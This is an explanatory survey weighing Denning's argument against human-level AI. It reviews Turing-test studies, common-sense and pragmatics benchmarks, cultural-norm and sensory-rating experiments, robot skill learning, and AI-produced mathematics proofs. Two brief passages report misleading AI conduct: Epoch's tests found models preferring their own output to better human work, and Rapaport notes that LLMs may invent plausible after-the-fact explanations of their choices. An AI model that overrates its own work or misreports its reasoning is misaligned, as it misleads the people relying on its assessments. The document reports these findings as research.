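Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so a model with broad knowledge has to withhold answers it could give. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be. Whether a machine seems human in these games depends partly on what people expect of machines, so the result could change as those expectations change.

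Four other researchers at the same university went much further, arguing in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* that LLMs already amount to AGI. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the experiment) and David Danks. According to the university's account by Erika Johnson, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They do not require a humanlike way of thinking, nor do they require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

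Chen and his co-authors consider three levels of evidence, not just the Turing test. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best LLMs have reached the lower two, and that this is enough because few people reach the third.

They answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. This answer has the same weakness as Turing's appeal to Helen Keller, since Hawking had a body and grew up able to move and speak before he became ill.

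Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build LLMs to produce language that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat that language as evidence of thought. He argues that it shows only that a machine behaves "as if" it were intelligent. He is right that a measure becomes less reliable when people design systems to do well on it. But he goes too far in describing LLMs as built expressly to deceive people who judge minds by behaviour, because GPT-4.5 did not do especially well at seeming human until Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a particular persona.

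Salvaggio also accepts that "as if" makes little difference when a task has a clear test of success, such as whether code runs. It matters more when the value of the words depends on who is speaking. For example, an LLM can't testify to being beaten by the police, even though it can write about it.

Alfredo Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation for what people do. They do have another explanation for what LLMs do, since engineers know that these systems work by statistical prediction. He would accept a claim of AGI only if this known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour.

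That requirement seems impossible to meet, because some mechanism explains everything a machine does, and the same is presumably true of a brain. If neuroscientists one day explained every human remark in terms of neurons, that would not mean that nobody had ever understood anything. Engineers also understand LLMs less well than Vannacci implies. They know how training works, but they lack a detailed account of how the resulting abilities emerged, as Leon Bergen told Johnson.

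In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) thinks it is a mistake to ask whether LLMs have passed "the" Turing test, because Turing tests vary in their rules and judges. What he calls credulous judges take a fluent conversation at face value, as most people do when they ask a chatbot a question. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for particular failings. LLMs generally satisfy the credulous judges but have not yet convinced the incredulous ones. He compares the verdict to that of a cooking contest, which depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food.

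Rapaport also sees a problem with Turing's idea of questioning a machine about its own sonnet. When an LLM explains why it chose a word, it may be making up a plausible reason afterwards. People do this too, so it doesn't show that LLMs are unintelligent, but it makes such explanations poor evidence of how the LLM chose the word. Rapaport concludes that whether people treat LLMs as intelligent matters more than whether they are. He doesn't think passing the Turing test is a reason to trust what an LLM writes. This is a sensible answer to the practical question, but it leaves open whether Denning is right about human-level AI.

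Many of these critics can accept Denning's objection to imitation without accepting that intelligence needs a living body. Vannacci says that AGI is not impossible in principle. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican told Communications of the ACM that ELIZA had "somewhat undermined" the Turing test, because deceiving people turned out to be easier than anyone had thought. His point is about human judges and would hold whether or not a machine without a body could think.

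In their August 2026 article in *Science*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues go further and propose that researchers stop measuring AI by its likeness to people. CHIA lists three replacements. "Diversity" means judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of ranking every system on a single scale up to human level. "Partnership" means asking whether people who work with the system become more capable or lose skills over time. "Systemicity" means looking at the system's effects on society, including people who never use it.

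Denning could welcome most of this, since he also wants machines that add to human powers. But the *Science* proposal would not help decide whether AGI is possible, because a system could suit its role and benefit society without having general intelligence, or have general intelligence and do neither.

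## Experiments on common sense, perception, culture and physical skill

Conversation tests Denning's claims only indirectly, since a judge may never raise a subject the machine handles badly. Researchers have also run direct tests in most of the five domains of tacit knowledge that, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, "elude machine learning". Many of these tests bear on Denning and Rousse's argument, in a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, that LLMs are unlikely to infer tacit knowledge from text because people cannot write about it. Even so, people's writing reveals more of this knowledge in some domains than in others.

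### Common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two that change what a pronoun refers to. The original example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" are the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators. Both readings are grammatical, so a reader has to know something about why a council might refuse a permit.

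The rules excluded sentences with easier clues. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant would not qualify, since pills cannot be pregnant. Neither would one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule like picking the nearest noun would be right only half the time.

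At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. The programs that later succeeded were networks trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. Such a network can replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and choose the version to which it assigns the higher probability. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences after training a network further on similar puzzles. By November another team had reached 90.1 per cent, using about 44,000 puzzles written by crowd workers.

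Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's developers, concluded that solving it does not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email, warning that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence. The conclusion seems right about general common sense. But the networks did learn something about permits and much else, so at least some common sense can be learned from text, even when nobody states it.

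More recent tests check for mistakes that no sensible adult would make. According to *BrainBench* (2026), the company Opper AI asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most recommended walking. Those answers took into account the short distance but not the need to bring the car.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that each ask for help with a plan that cannot work and include figures that could prompt a model to calculate. Some involve a tool that lacks a property the task requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve using a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not then supply the plan.

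Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 LLMs, passing 54.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5 per cent. Eight models scored below 30 per cent. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

These scores are weak evidence of how often LLMs make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that produced failures. They had a strong model attempt each draft question and disguised the trap better if the model spotted it.

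Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. For cases in which four models had noticed the trap but gone along with the plan anyway, they asked about the same facts without the misleading task. More than 90 per cent of the answers were correct. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models had already shown that they knew about these traps. For two of the four, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, the more common failure was failing to mention the problem at all, and the follow-up excluded those cases.

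Another of their experiments is more convincing. They told two models to check whether a task was feasible before starting it, and scores rose substantially. The instruction contained no facts about spoons or lighters, so the models must already have had many of the facts they needed. People with common sense don't normally need the reminder, so the models do fall short of people here. But this step in Denning's argument implies that a model trained on text will lack the knowledge, and these models' main trouble seems to be using it.

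### Implied meaning and tact

Denning says that context reveals whether someone is being sarcastic or sincere, and whether a situation calls for tact or humour. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared LLMs with 1,907 people on several tests of this kind. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony and at least as good at understanding hints. It had trouble with faux pas, in which a speaker offends someone unintentionally, for example by criticising curtains that the listener has just bought. GPT-4 usually recognised that the remark was hurtful but would not say whether the speaker knew the curtains were new. It answered correctly when asked which was more likely, so it had apparently made the inference but been too cautious to state it.

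In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) keep a question the same and change the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a reprimand when a father says it sternly to a daughter playing a computer game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses among five possible meanings, and each wrong one would be plausible in some other situation.

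On 400 hard items, people averaged 88 per cent. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Models often chose too strong a meaning. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

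The 21-point difference probably exaggerates the usual gap. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five people agreed on its meaning, which favours human participants. They also chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed about them. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

However, each item describes the relevant situation in a sentence or so, which removes much of the work of figuring out the context. Denning argues that the assumptions behind a conversation rest on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones. Old friends can understand a remark that would mean nothing to a stranger. A short multiple-choice question cannot test that kind of understanding, which a person new to the group would also lack.

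### Norms in different cultures

People rarely write down how appropriate it is to laugh at a job interview or cry on a bus. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios like these, which combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each one.

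Its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who has no objection to singing on a bus counts as inaccurate if most people object. Strimling and colleagues answer that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of what other people accept. That is partly true, but participants might well have done better if they had been asked to predict the average.

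GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes. It predicted 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which they rated 7.7. It may have underrated reading in church because people rarely mention that a congregation reads from hymn books. Different models made correlated errors, so the errors may come from gaps in what people write. Even so, the study is strong evidence against Denning's step as applied to American manners, since the models learned them mostly from text, without being given a list.

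Americans write a great deal online, and other cultures are less well represented. Yan Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024). The models' default answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the later models to answer as someone from a particular country, the match improved for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries. The models therefore contained some information about other values that did not appear in their default answers.

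*Global PIQA* (2025), a larger project, tests everyday knowledge. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The main test has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties, and about 60 per cent of the questions involve things like local foods and customs. Some commercial models average over 90 per cent, but the best score was only 59 per cent for Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, and 63 per cent for Meitei, from north-eastern India.

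Low scores could mean that models process these languages poorly. To separate language from culture, the researchers also translated 103 questions with little cultural content into 131 language varieties. In Lingala, a Central African language, the best score was 92 per cent on the translated questions and 72 per cent on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, the best scores were 95 and 76 per cent. The translated questions were harder to guess because they had four possible answers instead of two. Models evidently handle the Lingala language much better than questions about its speakers' everyday life, although different teams wrote the local questions and some sets may be harder than others.

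Denning and Rousse wrote that many people live in circumstances where they cannot express themselves, and that their knowledge is missing from the world's texts. *Global PIQA* supports this claim. But the researchers could write the missing knowledge down in a sentence or two, so Collins would call much of it relational, meaning that people could state it but have had no reason to. It is missing from the training data because few people have published it, and more writing in these languages would help.

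### Colour, sound, taste and movement

Perception may be the hardest thing to learn about from text, because an LLM trained only on text has never seen a colour or heard a note. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues described pairs of stimuli to three GPT models in text, giving colours as numerical codes. They showed each model three examples of human ratings, then asked it how similar the stimuli in each further pair were.

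Correlation was used to measure how closely the models' ratings agreed with people's. It is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model reached 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a clarinet and a violin sound different on the same note. Models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as many listeners do. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

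This shows that text carries a lot of information about how things look and sound, but some of it is there because people deliberately wrote it down. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves, harmonic ratios and the colour spectrum, which books on music and optics have described for centuries. Fewer people have written systematically about timbre or about how one taste resembles another, and agreement was lower for both.

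The most detailed study of what text leaves out is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of human ratings for thousands of English words:

- The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, cover nine features. Xu and colleagues used seven of them, none of which asks directly about the senses or movement. The seven include how pleasant a word is, how exciting it is, and how easily it brings an image to mind.
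- The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, ask how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, one of which is sensation inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling, or with their torso.

Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and analysed 4,442 words that appear in both collections. Their only change was to ask how much "human beings" experience each word, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

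Agreement with ratings averaged over many people was high for features such as pleasantness, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.93. Its correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features (four models on seven features), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4.

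A model might rate single features well and still relate words in an unusual way. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is much more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as coordinates and calculated the straight-line (Euclidean) distances between words. They then correlated the distances based on a person's ratings with those based on a model's. Agreement was best for the non-sensory features. The GPT models did only slightly worse on the senses and much worse on movement, while Google's did badly on both.

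Xu and colleagues suggest that either people describe movements less often than sights or sounds, or knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The results are consistent with both explanations, but only the second would support Denning's claim that embodiment is essential.

Xu and colleagues then examined whether training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on pictures as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. As expected if images help, the newer models improved most on features closely tied to vision, such as how easily a word brings an image to mind, and least on features such as taste. How closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because people see many of the things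 they handle.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these models differed in much more than their use of images, so the pattern does not prove that images caused the improvement. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older GPT models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour. Images may well help, but some of the improvement seems to have come from better training on text.

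The main models in Xu's study date from 2023, and the gap in ratings has since narrowed. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 newer models to rate nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.87 expected between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that models also improve substantially after further training on some of the Lancaster ratings.

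Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference between models and people when they asked an open-ended question. They gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were no better. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

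As with the impossible plans, the models could use much of the relevant knowledge when a question pointed to it but often did not use it unprompted. This result probably supports Denning more than any other here, since it suggests that people connect abstract words to experience in a way that training on text does not reproduce. It is less clear whether this affects performance. Associating "justice" with "law" and not with anger is not in itself a failure, and someone would have to show which tasks a model does worse as a result.

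Models that take images as input still perform poorly on some senses. The model in *FoodSense* (2026) predicts people's ratings of the taste, smell, texture and sound of food from photographs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with those ratings, the highest of the models compared. Sound was among the hardest to predict, but people also agreed less about it.

### How robots learn a skill

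Denning writes that "our performance skills in thousands of domains cannot be communicated to machines", but robotics researchers mostly use demonstrations, simulation, and trial and error, often together, rather than trying to describe a skill to the robot.

In learning from demonstration, a person steers the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint positions many times a second. Training adjusts a network until, given the images and positions from one moment, it outputs the movement the person made next. The person never explains anything. Errors can build up with this method because a small slip leaves the gripper in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next movement is likely to be worse. A person can take over when the robot goes wrong, and the engineers can add these corrections to the training data.

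Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, requires only a way to score the result. The robot varies its movements, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. This can take millions of attempts and break equipment, so engineers often begin in a simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. Simulated friction, weight and lighting never exactly match reality, so engineers vary them at random to teach the network movements that work under a range of conditions, including, they hope, the real ones.

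Some results with household chores are impressive. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 network had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The network had learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in some 100 homes, as well as from other robots, pictures and text. It still made frequent mistakes in choosing what to do and in moving. That November, the company reported that a newer network had also learned from people's corrections and its own practice. One robot using this network made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the added training more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

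Long chores remain difficult for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams had to complete 50 household tasks with a simulated robot, using 10,000 demonstrations from the organisers. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished tasks. Even a robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step chore only about 60 per cent of the time.

Some high scores also depend on familiar conditions. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues tested networks that succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. After modest changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position, success fell below 30 per cent in some cases. The networks often ignored the wording of their instructions, which suggests that they had learned particular movements for particular scenes. Denning complained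 in 1988 that expert systems failed in situations their designers did not foresee, and robots that learn still have this problem.

Table tennis is a cleaner test of skill because the robot's opponent is trying to win. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm trained largely in simulation had won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced players. It struggled with fast balls and heavy spin. In April 2026, Sony AI reported much stronger play in *Nature*. Its robot, Ace, which also learned in simulation, won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. An expert player's ability to read spin and timing is a good example of somatic tacit knowledge, and neither team needed anyone to explain that ability in order to train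 its robot.

### Denning's violinist

In 2007, Toyota showed a robot that played Elgar's *Pomp and Circumstance* on the violin. Engineers had prepared its movements for that piece, so the performance did not show that a machine can learn to play.

A more relevant example is *HandelBot*, a 2026 project in which two robot hands learned to play five well-known tunes on a real piano. The hands first practised in simulation, but they often missed notes on the real piano because the simulated fingers did not behave quite like the real ones. The system then corrected itself using about 30 minutes of playing, which made it 1.8 times as accurate as the simulation-trained version. Virtuoso playing requires much more than hitting the right keys at the right time.

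Virtuosos also shape the timing and loudness of every note, usually without being able to say how. On a piano, sensors can record this as the moment and speed of each key press. A public collection called MAESTRO contains about 200 hours of such recordings from an international competition, and networks trained on similar data can generate expressive timing. The violin is much harder, since the player continually adjusts the bow's speed, pressure and position while listening to the tone, but sensors can measure those things too. A robot that practised with such recordings, and with listeners' ratings of its own attempts, would learn in roughly the way Denning says machines cannot. Nobody has built one that plays like a virtuoso, so Denning is right about present performance. But the other results give little reason to think that machines cannot acquire the skill because no one can describe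 it.

Denning's remaining point is that a robot could not grasp how the musician or the audience feels. Feeling might be necessary for playing well, perhaps because a violinist who is moved by a phrase shapes it differently. If so, robots should continue to sound worse than human players in blind comparisons. If listeners could not tell the difference, the robot might still feel nothing, and some people would reasonably prefer the human performance because they want to hear someone who means it. Their preference would not be evidence that the robot plays badly.

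### Results for each of Denning's domains

Denning's domain of daily dealings covers both conversation and physical surroundings. The table puts implied meaning there and household chores under skill.

| Domain | Performance shown | Performance lacking | What no behavioural test can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Over 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019; much unstated everyday knowledge when a question points to it | Noticing unprompted that a plan cannot work; the best of 12 models did so in 55% of deliberately difficult cases | Whether a correct answer comes with understanding in Searle's sense |
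| Daily dealings with others | Irony and hints at about human level or better | Judging how strongly a remark is meant; long shared histories remain largely untested | Whether the machine cares about the person |
| Feelings and perceptions | Close agreement with people on pitch, loudness and colour; good ratings of how pleasant words are | Weaker agreement on taste, timbre and movement; few spontaneous links between abstract words and emotions | Whether the machine experiences anything |
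| Performance skills | Some chores in unfamiliar homes; table tennis wins against elite players; simple piano tunes | Long chores, changed conditions, virtuoso violin playing | Whether a robot musician feels the music |
| Social and historical culture | Predictions of American norms closer to the average than nearly all individuals' ratings | Everyday knowledge in cultures with little published text | Whether the machine belongs to a culture or only predicts its members' judgements |

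## AI at expert work, and what researchers expect

Denning says that experts cannot put much of their expertise into words, and he calls the machines he warns about "low-intelligence". Both remarks suggest that AI should do badly at work that takes people years to learn. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but they did noticeably worse at research and office work that nobody can grade automatically.

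### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair includes two points. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point has twelve others at distance one, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the total rises to about 6n. With well-chosen spacings, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum is n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

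OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for distances in a plane.

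People had little part in finding the proof. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and ran it on a collection of Erdős's problems to test it. Outside mathematicians checked the result and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of their colleagues, Daniel Litt, called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

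Commenting on the achievement, the number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, was more modest, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In the same article, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said that AIs can explore difficult territory for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. Several experts said that a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed richer ideas than a counterexample did.

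These descriptions are compatible. The model applied known tools where nobody had thought to use them, and much of what people call insight consists of doing that. Persistence may have mattered too, but it alone would not lead anyone to use number theory to look for points in a plane.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The second result is short enough to print. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn three numbers into three others. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its rates of change at a point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, inputs close to that point all have different outputs. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

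In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and a reader can check the others by hand.

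The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog *What's new*. He noted that checking it is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Over a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients that can be chosen freely.

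Mathematicians then explained most of the cancellation. A cubic polynomial is usually the product of three different linear factors, so it can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplication therefore sends three different linear-quadratic pairs to the same cubic. If the cubic changes only slightly, its roots stay apart, so near any one pair it remains clear which factor stood alone. The map is therefore reversible nearby but not overall. The difficult part is fitting it into three ordinary coordinates, and Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why that works.

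The machine produced the answer before people understood it. It is less clear how much a person contributed to the search. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The conjecture remains open for maps with two variables.

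### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. It is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of those zeros limit how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

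1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

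Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and reported no errors in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This result needed much more human guidance than the unit distance disproof. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied some of the ideas and much of the technical mastery, in an area where Alpöge says he has little. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise concludes that the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise. By comparison, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

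Denning could reasonably point to Alpöge's sense of which approach was worth trying. Mathematicians develop that sense over years and often cannot justify it. But one collaboration is not enough to show that only a person could have supplied it.

A small test by the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams gives a better idea of how much an expert's hint helps. In October, an internal Anthropic model had refuted two long-standing hypotheses about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams recognised the approach because she had been suggesting it to her students for years. One of them, Shyan Akmal, had written up some unsuccessful attempts by March 2023. She gave his notes and two published papers to two publicly available models. Claude Fable 5.1 refuted a related conjecture in about 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in about 27. After one more prompt,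 each model reached a point from which known steps lead to the full result. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

The hint evidently mattered a lot to those two models. But a set of notes was enough to convey it, so it wasn't tacit knowledge in Denning's sense. The stronger internal model also reached the same approach, presumably without seeing the notes.

Hardly anyone yet understands the Riemann proof. Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of Alpöge's outline. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it takes from the Lean code or leaves for later. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the proof and two other AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they are, and puts the proof last. Every step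 of it is explicit, but mathematicians still don't understand it well enough to use its ideas elsewhere. That supports Denning's view that expertise is more than a collection of stated facts, but not his view that machines will therefore fail at what experts do.

### Why it matters that someone can check the answer

A reliable check lets people use a system that is usually wrong. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the user can simply keep that one. Without such a program, someone has to read 500 plausible attempts or pick one at random, and a random pick is right only 1 per cent of the time.

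Checking also makes very long arguments possible. At one mistake per million lines, a proof as long as Alpöge's would contain about 17 mistakes. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can try again before later steps depend on it.

Automatic checking also helps with reinforcement learning, because using a program to score millions of proofs or pieces of code costs far less than paying people to do it. Models therefore get much more practice at tasks like writing proofs and code than at, say, deciding which of six findings a report should lead with.

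The mathematics is still impressive. A checker can recognise a proof, but a model has to propose it first, and these problems have far too many possible proofs to try blindly. However, because mathematics has checkers, success there is a poor guide to how well the same models will do in work without them.

### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the group's scoring guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch ran the tests partly because ordinary benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because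 developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

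These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, so they apply mainly to work like Epoch's and cannot represent expert work in general. They are still more informative than most benchmarks because the work is compared with what an employer would accept. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month. A fixed barrier at the present level would not produce such a rise, although there could still be one higher up.

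In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The gap between the engineering and the research is still interesting, because software engineers get constant feedback about whether something works, but researchers don't get that when deciding whether a set of experiments answers a question.

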